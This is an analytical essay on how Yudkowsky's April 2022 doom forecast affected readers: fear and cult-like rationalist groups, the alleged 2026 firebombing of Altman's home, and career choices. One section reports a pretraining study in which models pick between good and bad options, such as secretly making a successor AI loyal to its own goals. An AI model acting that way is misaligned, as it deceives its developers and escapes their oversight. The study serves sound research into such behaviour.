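Valentine argued that the fear works like an addiction. Thinking intensely about the end of the world distracts a person from some pain they can't bear to feel, but doesn't remove it, so they keep returning to the same thoughts. When many people do this together, they alarm one another and the habit grows stronger. He called the result a game that most players mistake for an effort to solve the problem of AI.

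Valentine thought Yudkowsky had made this game more exciting by skillfully combining terror with insight, though he doubted that Yudkowsky had meant to. He also said several times that the danger from AI might be real, but he claimed that people could not see it clearly or do anything useful about it while they were frightened. He advised them to notice the fear in their bodies, a few seconds at a time, and to stop trying to think their way out of it.

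As evidence, Valentine offered a test. A racing heart prepares the body to fight or run, so if someone's survival doesn't depend on what they do in the next few minutes, their body is responding to a danger that isn't there. One commenter objected that a person could be locked in a room without water, behind a door with a five-digit code. Trying every combination at one per second would take almost 28 hours, so the prisoner can't escape within minutes but certainly has something to fear. Someone replied that the prisoner would still do better to work through the combinations calmly. That seems right, but it only shows that panic is unhelpful, whereas Valentine had claimed it was a hallucination.

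The post got 180 comments. One reader recognized their own past in it and thought the advice would have helped them and their work, though they still believed AI might kill everyone. Another described friends who competed over who was more worried, because greater alarm suggested greater intelligence, and who announced the end of the world whenever a company released a new model. This commenter would have dismissed such a group as lunatics if they had read about it in a book.

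Other readers said that Valentine had wrongly assumed everyone shared his history. Two said they feared extinction without any of the feelings he described. One of them would much rather have been exploring new frontiers than preventing disasters, and was disappointed that reality did not allow it. The commenter gjm would have considered the post very valuable if Valentine had written that some people fear AI for unrelated emotional reasons. Richard Ngo found much of it useful but rejected the choice between quitting and staying addicted. He expected that people who were still coming to terms with their emotions had done almost all the good and important work in history.

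Some accused Valentine of using a cult's methods himself. He had told readers that wanting an answer to the AI problem was a symptom of the addiction, so any objection could count as further proof. One critic said the same argument would work on a Red Sox fan. Another asked whether the FBI would rescue a cult member by telling them that their anger proved the FBI right. A third felt helpless after only skimming the post and thought it taught people to distrust themselves, the habit it was supposed to cure.

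One commenter suggested giving the same research problem to two groups, one in "doom mode" and one in "sober mode", and seeing which made more progress. This experiment would test Valentine's claim about work better than the personal stories in the thread. Those stories show that some people were living as he described and that others with the same beliefs weren't.

### How harmful groups formed

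Brennan looked at more extreme cases. Perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs have come out of the rationalist community. The best known are the Zizians, a loose group of vegan anarchists linked to six violent deaths. Another, Black Lotus, was a camp at the Burning Man festival whose leader had a lot of control over its members. At Leverage Research, an independent research organization, some teams broke one another down in very long psychological sessions and came to fear demons.

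Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that beliefs were the main cause of the harm in their groups, whereas academics often treat such beliefs as an excuse for what the leader wants to do anyway. The beliefs they blamed were about decision-making and psychology, not forecasts about AI. The Zizians held an obscure version of decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, under which a person should always escalate when threatened. Leverage claimed to have a theory that explained the whole human mind. Black Lotus's leader taught that people choose everything for hidden, selfish reasons.

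Less directly, expecting AI to destroy humanity made other careers seem pointless to people who lacked the skills to work on AI safety, and some of them joined any project that might let them help. Others spent many hours trying to repair their minds because they thought their depression or procrastination was keeping them from preventing extinction. An interviewee familiar with the Zizians said such enormous stakes gave every action great meaning, which was empowering but also made people obsess over whether they were bad. Even a quarrel about the dishes could feel as serious as a gunfight with the police.

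The same belief helped one of Brennan's interviewees a lot. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined Benton House, the first rationalist group house. He got out of bed in the morning by telling himself that the whole future depended on his learning to program. He thinks nobody can live like that forever, but he did learn, and he now works as a programmer and donates to AI safety and global health charities.

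According to Brennan, groups stayed healthy when they had to accomplish something outside the group, like getting a job or building a dome in the desert, and went wrong when they spent their time analyzing one another. One person remembered tense ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip was a sign of disloyalty.

Isolation, often accidental, made this worse. Leverage's researchers lived together to save money, and the organization also provided meals, transport and help in a crisis. Some of them lost touch with everyone else and felt helpless when they left. Rationalists outside Leverage added to the isolation by making its members defend the organization at parties, so members went to fewer parties.

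Brennan doesn't discuss the April 2022 post, and ten interviews can't show whether rationalists form harmful groups more often than other people do. One interviewee suspected that they are only "more interestingly dysfunctional". The interviews suggest that fear of extinction makes a bad group more dangerous, but that such a group forms only when people are isolated and have something else to believe in.

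Brennan's advice partly supports Yudkowsky. Brennan wants rationalists to talk more about things a person shouldn't do even with a really good argument for doing them, and Yudkowsky had spent much of the April 2022 post on this. But Brennan also tells people to distrust any long, abstract argument that one thing is so important that nothing else matters. Bensinger's argument that the long-term future outweighs anyone's next few decades comes close to that, though he didn't want people to neglect their friends or their own happiness.

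### Prophets, and whether the resemblance matters

Critics have also compared the forecast itself to religious prophecy. *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, Gareth Watkins's 2025 *New Statesman* review of the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, called the rationalist subculture and its offshoots "an often racist cult". Watkins drew on the literary critic Frank Kermode, who argued that people live in the middle of history and imagine the end of the world to give that history a shape and a direction.

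Watkins thinks Yudkowsky is really writing about death. Yudkowsky's younger brother died in 2004 at 19, and Yudkowsky wrote a eulogy that rejected every comforting idea about the death. In Watkins's account, Yudkowsky first hoped that a godlike AI would let people live forever, and later decided it would kill them all. Watkins compares such an AI to a very strong superhero, and prefers the philosopher Simone Weil's God, who gives up power and withdraws from the world.

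Valentine's memory of how "epic" everything felt fits Kermode's idea well. But Watkins overstates Yudkowsky's position when he writes that Yudkowsky rejects the possibility of ever aligning AI. Yudkowsky's complaint is that nobody will manage it in time. Watkins also admits that he can't say whether AI will one day kill everyone.

That admission points to the main reply to the cult charge, which is that a group's resemblance to a cult doesn't make its forecast false. AI may be dangerous even if a man started worrying about it because he was afraid of death. To find out, someone has to examine how AI systems behave and whether people can control them, since Yudkowsky's childhood isn't evidence about either question.

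The reply is correct, but most people don't have time to examine every group that predicts disaster. In the April 2022 thread, one commenter doubted that anybody who judged the community by its image would have contributed much anyway. Yitz answered that the commenter probably hadn't looked deeply into the claims of the Church of Scientology, and that this was no failure of reason. Many groups have expected the end of the world, and all have been wrong so far. That's a fair reason for a busy stranger like Yitz's brother to look into other things first, though a much weaker one for someone who has already studied the arguments.

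The reply also doesn't address what the message does to people who believe it. Wil Perkins, an EA Forum user who rejects Yudkowsky's forecast, wrote that those who agree with him "have a doomsday cult style of thought" and warned that their intense beliefs would lead to attacks on people working in AI. Such attacks would be just as bad if the forecast were true, as would Valentine's despair in 2016 and the ten-hour conversations at Leverage. An argument that AI is dangerous therefore doesn't settle whether the group is harming its members.

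Brennan's suggestions for avoiding a harmful group don't depend on the forecast either. Brennan recommends keeping work, housing and therapy separate, having several friends who aren't rationalists, and checking popular beliefs with someone you didn't meet through the group. One interviewee's simpler test for whether a project had become a cult was whether its members regularly left the house.

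## The charge that predicting doom helps to bring it about

A self-fulfilling prophecy is a prediction that helps to cause what it predicts. If enough people hear that a sound bank is about to fail, their withdrawals can ruin it. Critics of the April 2022 post, and of warnings about AI more generally, have suggested five ways this could happen with AI. Capable people might give up, or those who gave the warning might lose their credibility before it is needed. Talk of AI's power might tempt someone to build it. Frightened people might turn to violence, and AI systems might learn to misbehave from reading predictions that they will.

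Discouragement and lost credibility depend on how hopeless the warning sounds, so they are a bigger problem for Yudkowsky's post than for milder statements. The other three effects could follow from almost any public claim that AI might kill everyone.

The charge is most serious if Yudkowsky's forecast was wrong. If the odds of survival were even, halving them would lower the chance of survival from 50 percent to 33 percent, but if humanity had almost no chance anyway, the post could not have lowered it by much.

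### Giving up

The post's discouraging effect lowered the odds of survival only if the field lost more good work because of the post than it gained. Some readers lost heart and others took up alignment because of it, so it isn't obvious whether the field lost or gained overall.

People can also give up on one approach while continuing with another. Yudkowsky didn't think that getting people to listen would be enough. One commenter accepted his pessimism about alignment but concluded that people should stop AGI from being built at all. The commenter gave policy a better than 50 percent chance of working if people tried it seriously, and thought it had received far too little attention. They argued that big technology companies are few and easy to inspect, and have a lot to lose by breaking the law. They also thought LessWrong had more influence than it realized, since the economist Tyler Cowen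 reads bloggers who read the site, and the journalist Malcolm Gladwell reads Cowen.

Others were doubtful. One pointed to the American moratorium on funding gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. Officials decided that a leading researcher's work didn't count as gain-of-function and kept funding it. The person who raised this example thought AI would be much harder to regulate. Vaniver asked what exactly the law would ban, since the likely culprit is someone running a program they believe is safe.

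The 50 percent figure was a guess. But even a 5 percent chance would be worth a lot of effort to someone who thinks technical alignment is nearly hopeless, and a reader could easily have concluded from the post that politics was hopeless too. Discouraging political work seems like a more plausible way for the forecast to do harm than causing researchers to leave en masse, though it's harder to detect.

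### Losing credibility too early

Another commenter expected some time to pass between the first AGI, or something close to it, and an AI that could kill everyone. People could still do useful alignment work in that period, but might no longer listen to anyone who had predicted doom. In this commenter's scenario, AI researchers would say that AGI had come and everybody was still alive. Yudkowsky would protest that he had never said it would kill everyone right away, and the researchers would repost old quotations that made it sound as if he had, making him and MIRI a "laughing stock" at exactly the wrong time.

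This is a good objection to stating a forecast with near-certainty. When people survive a powerful new system, someone who put the risk at 20 percent loses little credibility, but someone who said survival was unattainable has much more to explain, even if he never gave a date.

Predictions of doom don't seem to have discredited concern about AI so far. AI has become far more capable since 2022 and people are still alive, yet concern has spread among those who build it. The 1,100 employees who signed the July 2026 letter and the company heads who backed a slowdown took the subject seriously. Most of them don't share Yudkowsky's estimate, however, so the concern may have kept its credibility in spite of him.

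The April 2022 thread also had a long argument about public relations. One commenter argued that everyone the community put off made the world a little more likely to end, so if it really wanted to save the world, it should hire PR professionals. Another answered that no group devoted to radical honesty could tolerate a PR department. Vaniver thought some enemies were unavoidable, because people who want to build AI would dislike hearing that they should stop.

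Yitz knew of someone with enormous cultural influence who had been interested in rationalism but lost interest after a Google researcher linked it to the alt-right. Race and IQ came up as another reason people had turned away. These stories suggest the community has a reputation problem, but not that the forecast of doom is its main cause.

### Attracting people who want to build it

One participant in that argument called Yudkowsky one of the best people they had seen at capturing attention, but terrible at getting others to do what he wanted. In the commenter's view, he drew people to a topic and they then did something else with it. The commenter cited Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as a genius at getting his way.

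On 3 February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that "eliezer has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023). Altman said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when few investors took the idea seriously, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. He added that Yudkowsky might someday deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

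Altman may have been teasing Yudkowsky. *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023), a reposted press article, describes the tweet as rubbing salt in a wound and says one could read it as trolling. Yudkowsky had recalled crying alone late at night after OpenAI's creation, thinking that this was what humanity had chosen to do. Altman also had an interest in making his best-known critic look like a founder of the industry. Still, he helped decide to start OpenAI and was in a position to know what influenced that decision.

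Critics also cite Elon Musk, who, according to a claim in the April 2022 thread, co-founded OpenAI after the community alarmed him about AI. In early 2023, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #2* that Musk had "freaked out about AI again" and was planning another company. By Mowshowitz's account, Musk had founded OpenAI to compete with Google and now wanted to compete with OpenAI because he found its chatbot ChatGPT "too woke", so fear was only one of his motives, at least the second time.

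Altman fits the pattern better. In a 2015 blog post quoted in Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, he said superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He helped found OpenAI the same year. Anyone who believes that an enormously powerful technology is certain to arrive has a reason to build it first, and fearing it can strengthen that reason.

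This is probably the best-supported of the five charges, but it's about the community's earlier work, since OpenAI and DeepMind were already years old when the announcement appeared in April 2022. Some of Yudkowsky's influence may also have come from his early enthusiasm for AGI, which his institute originally set out to build. Nobody knows how much later the companies would have appeared without him.

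The post included the idea that a careful company that stops only hands the job to a careless one, which makes stopping look pointless. Yudkowsky meant this as a reason for despair, but a manager at an AI developer could use it to justify carrying on.

### Violence

In the post's imagined interview, the questioner asks whether it is unwise to speak plainly when "fools may be driven to desperation" because they believe the situation is hopeless but refuse to respond with dignity. Yudkowsky answers that caution hadn't worked and that no plans were left for a panic to disrupt. He accepts that some people who overhear the conversation may do unhelpful things, but he thinks that in any future where humanity survives, people talked about the danger openly.

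The claim that there are no plans left to disrupt depends on Yudkowsky's forecast. Someone who gives alignment a 30 percent chance of success, as Vanessa Kosoy did, thinks a violent act could still ruin a lot.

Four years later, a man allegedly did what the questioner had feared. Prosecutors say that at about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, 20-year-old Daniel Moreno-Gama threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's San Francisco home. It set fire to an outside gate. The Next Web (2026) reported that Altman was at home. Within an hour, Moreno-Gama allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair, and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt.

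*Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, 2026) says that police found him with kerosene, incendiary devices and a document whose first part was titled "Your Last Warning". In it he allegedly called for killing AI executives and investors, listed names and addresses, and admitted trying to kill Altman. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) reports that the document also discussed "our impending extinction". On Discord he had called himself "Butlerian Jihadist", after a war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'* quotes him as writing, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act."

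If the document is his, the connection between this attack and the fear of extinction is very strong. But no court had ruled on the evidence when these reports appeared. Fortune (2026) listed state charges that included two counts of attempted murder, and he pleaded not guilty. On 8 July a judge set the date of a preliminary hearing, and ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that new details about his mental health had come out, which could complicate simple accounts of his motive.

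The connection to MIRI is much weaker. Prosecutors didn't mention Yudkowsky or the April 2022 post when they announced the charges, and neither did Lozano and Oyekanmi in their account of the complaint. Moreno-Gama would have been about 16 when the post came out. His known link to an organized group was slight. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, said in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that he had joined its public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. It found no explicit call to violence in them but had flagged one as "ambiguous". Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reported that both protest groups condemned the attack and said that he had never been a member.

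Other incidents are harder to connect with fear of extinction, because people can hate an AI company for many other reasons. Somebody fired a gun at Altman's home two days after the first attack, but *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the authorities had tied only the firebombing to hatred of AI. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026), in the *Wall Street Journal*, described a surge of threats. One man walked into Anthropic's lobby and said that an executive was going to be killed and he needed to warn someone. Another, who had applied for a job there under a false name, allegedly threatened employees' children over something he said the company had stolen.

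*You can't trust violence*, a LessWrong post, called the firebombing the first violent incident in the name of AI safety that its author knew of. It mentioned one earlier threat that the author considered credible, from a former member of Stop AI. The threat was surprising because the group had an explicit policy of nonviolence from the start.

#### Who bears some of the blame

Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* blamed the people who had warned about extinction for "a new wave of political violence", and argued that extreme acts seem logical to someone who thinks doom is likely enough. But Dossier included the gunfire in this wave. Also, for killing an executive to seem logical, someone who expects extinction must believe that the killing would prevent it.

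Yudkowsky disputed that step three days after the firebombing. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he argued that shutting down any one company, researcher or country's data center wouldn't change where AI was heading, because the others would continue. He thought only an international treaty restricting the specialized hardware used for advanced AI could work. He acknowledged, quoting the humorist P. J. O'Rourke on taxes and guns, that governments enforce laws by force, but he saw an important difference between that and violence by individuals. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, listed Nate Soares of MIRI among the prominent people in AI safety who unambiguously condemned the firebombing.

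Yudkowsky had made the same argument in 2022 about careful companies, and now he added a remedy. Some readers found his presentation incomplete. When he compared such violence to killing puppies, which doesn't cure cancer, a commenter on the post said he put too much emphasis on how evil the act was and wanted him to spend more time on why some people think killing Altman would help. Someone else asked what people should do if the law refused to act, and was told that, from Yudkowsky's point of view, the result would be extinction and, with luck, "dying with some dignity". Another reader observed that anyone hoping to stop AI by force would eventually have to fight the American and Chinese militaries, which is harder than passing a law.

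The AI policy writer Dean Ball thought that pause movement leaders' condemnations of violence felt more like the disclaimer "this is not financial advice" than a sincere wish to prevent it. This is unfair to the April 2022 post, which argued at length against desperate acts when there was no attack to apologize for. But the post could have been firmer for frightened readers, because Yudkowsky also told readers not to take it as a promise that he would "play nice" and described himself as only relatively safe to be around.

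Altman responded to the attack by calling fear of AI justified and asking everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric". Jordyn Abrams, who studies extremism, made a similar request in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, asking AI leaders to be open about the risks but to avoid "doomerism" and base their statements on facts rather than fear. That is good advice about exaggeration, but it doesn't help someone who has looked at the facts and finds them terrifying. Platformer also pointed out that Altman and other AI executives had themselves spent a decade talking about AI in existential terms.

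We can't tell from one alleged attacker how often warnings lead to violence. Many people have heard that AI may kill everyone, and nearly all of them have harmed no one. But even a few violent people would be dangerous, so people who give this warning have good reason to explain why violence won't work, as Yudkowsky did.

### What AI systems learn from reading about AI

Language models first learn by predicting enormous amounts of text, a stage called pretraining. Much of this text comes from the internet, including stories about evil computers and essays on how AI might deceive people. Developers then train the model to behave as a helpful assistant. If most of the pretraining text about AI assistants describes them turning on their makers, the model might predict that behavior from an assistant and produce it when acting as one.

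In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested how text about AI affects a model's behavior by training four versions of a small model with 6.9 billion parameters. The first was trained on ordinary web text. The second was trained on web text with nearly everything about AI removed, along with unfriendly depictions of other nonhuman minds. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which an AI faced a difficult choice. The AI behaved badly in one version's documents and well in the other's.

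They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 short scenarios, each with a good and a bad option. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. Of the scenarios, 2,671 came from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the invented documents covered similar situations. The other 1,503 came from textbooks, and none of the invented documents matched them.

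| What the model read | Bad choices, article scenarios | Bad choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Training on text about AI did make the models behave worse, but adding more stories of bad behavior had only a modest effect. It raised the rate of bad choices by six percentage points on scenarios that matched the stories and not at all on others. After the usual assistant training, the model trained on those stories made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behavior easier to train away. When they added the stories only near the end of pretraining, some of the harm remained after assistant training.

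The good examples had a much larger effect. After assistant training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose badly 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text.

The models in this experiment are far weaker than the leading ones, and choosing between two answers is much simpler than acting in the world. Tice and colleagues also had the resources for only one training run of each kind, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary by chance.

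They also didn't test the effect of writing like the April 2022 post. Some of their scenarios came from similar sources, including *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI systems escape human control. But the invented documents describe what an AI does and why, whereas Yudkowsky's post is mostly about how people should behave when they expect to lose. Filtering also removed science fiction and neutral discussion of AI from the training data, so the filtered model's better score doesn't show how much harm predictions of doom do on their own.

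A single post would hardly matter anyway. Tice and colleagues wrote about 7.4 million bad-behavior documents, an average of 2,780 for each matching scenario, to get that six-point increase. If there is a problem, it comes from everything people have written about dangerous AI, including novels and technical papers. The results don't support silence as the solution either. Adding helpful documents worked better than removing the frightening ones, and many of the helpful documents discuss the danger openly by describing an AI that considers doing something harmful and decides against it. Adding them lowered the models' average score on tests of general ability by at most 4 percentage points.

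### The cost of saying nothing

Predictions can also prevent what they predict. An engineer who warns that a bridge will collapse hopes that somebody will close and repair it, and nobody faults the warning if the bridge then stays up. One commenter in the April 2022 thread thought that if Yudkowsky had never existed, far fewer people would now be convinced that AI is dangerous. If the danger is real, his silence would have done harm too, and that harm would have been hard to see because nobody can identify the researchers who never heard of the problem.

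This reply is strongest when the warning tells people what they can do. An engineer who warns that a bridge will fall accomplishes less if he says nothing can prevent it. In April 2022 Yudkowsky told people to keep improving the odds, but he opened by saying that survival was unattainable, and he didn't offer a plan. His 2026 argument for a treaty was at least as grim about what would happen without one, but it gave readers something specific to ask of their governments.

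A warning also adds less when many people are already giving it. After the attack on Altman's home, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch argued that activism by non-experts now adds little, because experts already talk about the risks, and that the violent outbreaks it leads to do great harm. His argument may be right about 2026, but it's less persuasive about April 2022, because Altman and other AI executives didn't sign their joint statement on the risk of extinction until the following year.

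## Who gave up, who joined and who changed course

A few readers of the April 2022 post described on LessWrong how it had affected their career plans. The clearest report of giving up came from joraine, a computer science student at MIT. Joraine and two friends were in their final year, planned to stay for a master's degree, and had all seriously considered working on AI. Joraine was torn between AI and cryptography or distributed systems, which might pay enough to fund large donations. Joraine wrote that the post had "singlehandedly convinced two of us" not to work on AI or alignment.

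### The MIT students' reasoning

Joraine reasoned that if Yudkowsky, an expert, was right, it was hopeless for them to try. Their only hope was that he was wrong and the field was "somewhat ridiculous or easily solved", in which case their help presumably wasn't needed.

This leaves out the possibility that alignment is hard but people can solve it. Paul Christiano said that many people in the field, including a plurality of those with meaningful AI experience, held roughly that view and thought Yudkowsky wildly overconfident. To conclude that the field was ridiculous, the students had to reject Yudkowsky's opinion while treating it as the opinion of everyone who worked on the problem.

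Rob Bensinger objected that a low chance of success isn't negligible. He also thought the students should instead ask how much good alignment work would do compared with their other options. He expected it to compare very well for anyone with a talent for it.

To estimate roughly how much the missing possibility matters, suppose the students' careers would improve humanity's odds of survival by 1 percent. Suppose also that they are 80 percent sure Yudkowsky is right, and split the remaining 20 percent evenly between the problem being hard but solvable and it being easy.

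| Humanity's chance of survival | Percentage points their work would add | How likely they think this is | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 80% | 0.0008 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 10% | 0.025 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 10% | 0.001 |

More than nine-tenths of the good the students could expect to do comes from the middle row, which joraine left out. The 1 percent is invented, but a smaller figure would shrink all three gains in about the same proportion. The students would still believe Yudkowsky was probably right, so this isn't the wishful thinking he had warned about.

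The commenter Not Relevant told joraine much the same thing without the arithmetic, adding that their work would be extremely valuable if Yudkowsky was miscalibrated. Bensinger objected to the "if" because Yudkowsky had repeatedly recommended supporting the work of Redwood Research, one of the groups Not Relevant had mentioned.

Not Relevant conceded this but objected to Bensinger's answer because many newcomers don't think the long-term future outweighs everything else. If they believe they have about ten years left, they may not want to spend them on a stressful career that raises humanity's chances from 0.1 to 0.2 percent. Not Relevant therefore thought newcomers needed to hear that the odds might be much better. That seems right, and it means the forecast could put off someone who reasoned soundly.

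It isn't clear how much the field lost in this case. Joraine had wanted to cure aging since childhood and saw AI as the best tool for it. The student knew about the danger mainly from hearing "smart people like Eliezer" mention it. Oliver Habryka preferred that such people stay out of AI unless they had a plan for making it safer, and thought it might be worth paying some of them to do something else. By his standard, the post did some good if it kept two capable programmers from speeding up AI.

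Joraine hadn't made a final decision either. In a later comment, the student was choosing between leaving school to found a cryptocurrency startup and doing a master's in AI, and wanted to know which kind of startup would make more money.

Alice Blair, another MIT student, later responded to the same fear by taking up AI safety work. Hooper, a blogger for the *Times of Israel*, described her as one of several students who dropped out because the future might be decided before they graduated, and who were "racing to shape" the technology. He didn't connect her decision with the April 2022 post, but the comparison shows that people who believe AI may soon kill everyone can respond differently.

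### Readers who said they were starting

A reader who went by P. commented on the April 2022 post that it had "finally convinced me to try to solve alignment" and encouraged everyone else to do the same. P. had also been reading a report from Christiano's research group on how to get an AI to reveal what it knows. P. saw little sense in the report's plan for using a solution to this problem, and concluded from the two documents that nobody knew what to do.

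Another reader had "very much" the same experience and decided to "somewhat radically" reorient their life. A third, Aditya, decided that they couldn't leave the problem to the experts and that catching up was just a matter of putting in the time. Aditya found the post motivating partly because most people never get a chance to save the world.

These readers drew the opposite conclusion from joraine. The MIT students took Yudkowsky's despair as evidence that their efforts would be wasted, while P. and Aditya took it as evidence that nobody else had the problem under control. People who have been relying on the experts learn from a post like this that the problem still needs people to work on it, but those who were already considering that work learn that it's probably impossible.

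A reader called deepy seemed to feel both effects. The thought of themselves and any future children dying soon made preventing a catastrophe seem more worthwhile than a highly paid job. But deepy said they would "probably go into art or something" if the chance of success were literally zero.

When Chris Leong asked about P.'s plans, P. had set aside four days in mid-April to see whether they could make any progress on alignment. P. planned to start by trying to express human values in a mathematical form that a computer could evaluate. P. lived in Europe, knew of no suitable organizations there, and expected alignment to be "just a hobby", though this was still more alignment research than P. had been doing.

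The most concrete step anyone in the thread reported was an application to the Atlas Fellowship by birdy, a newcomer who was not yet 18. Someone had pointed birdy to the fellowship, which offered high school students $50,000. Leong also suggested an introductory course on AGI safety, though it might not accept minors. Another commenter advised birdy to lie about their age or just not mention it. Birdy replied that they had very firm rules about not lying, but thought not mentioning their age might be worth a try.

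Leong went through the comments suggesting courses and free advice calls to people who sounded interested. At least one, Richard Kennaway, turned him down, saying he had no ideas about alignment, shared Yudkowsky's pessimism, and preferred to "cultivate my garden". Yudkowsky gave newcomers much less help. When someone on LessWrong asked what advice he had for a person entering the field so late, he answered that he had none at the moment, because it wasn't clear to him what made a difference anymore. Leong may deserve some of the credit for the post's recruits, since he suggested what they could do next.

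People already in the field had a similar complaint. Evan Gaensbauer, another commenter, said Yudkowsky seemed to believe nearly every approach to alignment would fail but hadn't explained what researchers should do instead. Gaensbauer asked whether they were supposed to give up or work for MIRI, and said some people felt they had been "hung out to dry".

These comments don't show what their writers were doing a year later. One of the writers created a prediction market, *Will I focus on the AI alignment problem*, on whether they would do so for the rest of their life. Anything that added "dignity points" would count. The creator bet yes. Another trader bet no, citing the "end of history illusion", people's tendency to think they have changed a lot in the past but won't change much in the future.

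### Whether most newcomers came because of the post

Later in the same thread, a commenter wrote that they "would not be surprised" if the post was the main reason most newcomers between April 2022 and April 2023 got into alignment. The commenter based this on occasional conversations with new people, most of whom reportedly said they hadn't realized how dire things looked or had thought MIRI was taking care of it.

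Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, thought this was quite unlikely, though he said it might depend on what counts as getting into alignment and on whether one gives more weight to the people who mattered most. Habryka considered "most" a high bar, but he had heard the same story very often from newcomers over the previous year or two. He said the post was "definitely the single post I've seen most frequently cited".

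Habryka could be right even if the larger claim is wrong. If a fifth of newcomers mentioned the April 2022 post and fewer than a tenth mentioned any other, it would be by far the most frequently mentioned post, even though four-fifths of newcomers had come for other reasons. Habryka also runs the site where Yudkowsky published it, so the newcomers he meets are probably more likely than others to have read it. Someone who entered through a university laboratory or a government office might never have heard of it.

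Estimates of the field's size suggest how many people would make a majority. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), Stephen McAleese counted roughly 300 people doing technical AI safety research and 100 doing other AI safety work, such as policy. His *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* put these figures at about 600 and 500. Growth from 400 to 1,100 in three years is about 40 percent a year. At that rate, the field would have added roughly 160 people in the first year, and the post would have to be the main reason more than 80 of them joined for the claim to hold among them.

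That isn't absurd for such a widely read post, but it's a lot. The real threshold is probably higher, because newcomers also replaced people who left. If "got into alignment" includes students who took a course and hobbyists like P., there were many more newcomers, and the post would have needed to persuade many more of them, though it's easier to persuade someone to take up a hobby than to change jobs.

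It's also hard for people to know why they made a decision. Most people who responded to the post were already reading LessWrong, and many had known the basic arguments for years. One commenter said it usually took him about a year to persuade someone that AI might be dangerous, and then they often "go off on one about quantum consciousness". A reader who was swayed by the post in an afternoon had probably been partly persuaded by other people already, but will remember the post better than the years of essays before it.

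Even people who sincerely say they joined because of the post might have joined without it. Someone who learned in April 2022 how dire things looked might have learned it from the news a year later, in which case the field gained a year of their work rather than a whole career. That year could still be valuable, especially if AGI comes soon.

Greenblatt's remark about weighting also applies to losses. If the discouraged researcher in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* did noticeably less work for a year, that could easily outweigh the work several hobbyists do on weekends. Headcounts wouldn't show this loss, because the researcher was still in the field.

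The commenter Not Relevant made the best case in the thread for caring about the number of researchers anyway. Not Relevant estimated that fewer than 500 people had ever worked on alignment, and argued that exceptional talent is so rare that a field can keep finding better people long after the first few hundred. Not Relevant thought anyone would need a special reason to expect failure even with a hundred times as many researchers. One possible reason is that the work has to be done in a fixed order, so extra people can't speed it up much. The value of the recruits therefore depends partly on the technical dispute between Yudkowsky and his critics.

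### What else was drawing people in

McAleese's figures show that the field kept growing after Yudkowsky's announcement, but not whether the announcement sped up or slowed that growth.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, eight months after the post. Millions of people could now talk to an AI that answered in fluent English and see for themselves that the technology was moving fast. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI said ChatGPT had helped change which opinions many groups considered respectable, and reported much more discussion of extinction risk, including among policymakers. MIRI's leaders would probably have mentioned Yudkowsky's post there if they had thought it mattered as much.

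Even in the eight months before ChatGPT, the announcement's effects are hard to isolate from those of other events. Google announced PaLM, its largest language model so far, on 4 April 2022, and OpenAI announced the image generator DALL-E 2 two days later. The commenter Not Relevant, who had been arguing in the thread that the field might still have decades, wrote that the past week's evidence had made 5 to 15 years seem most likely, then published a separate post calling on the leaders of effective altruism to raise the alarm. Not Relevant attributed this to the new results, though the timing alone would suggest that Yudkowsky's announcement was the cause.

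The field also gained a large funder in February 2022, when the FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, launched with plans to give away at least $100 million that year, partly for AI safety. His company collapsed in November, the same month that ChatGPT came out. The number of people who entered the field in 2022 would therefore reflect the rise and fall in funding and the release of ChatGPT, as well as the LessWrong post.

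University organizers were building another way into the field. *Are we cooked?* (edwardf8, 2026), a student's account of a workshop run by groups at MIT and Harvard, describes these groups as part of a network of college clubs that get most of their money from effective altruist funders. The clubs attract students with reading groups, then invite the interested ones to spend time with other people who care about the problem. This kind of recruiting was happening at joraine's own university. Students who had lost heart over a post could hear a more hopeful view from a classmate, and others could end up doing alignment research without ever having seen the post.

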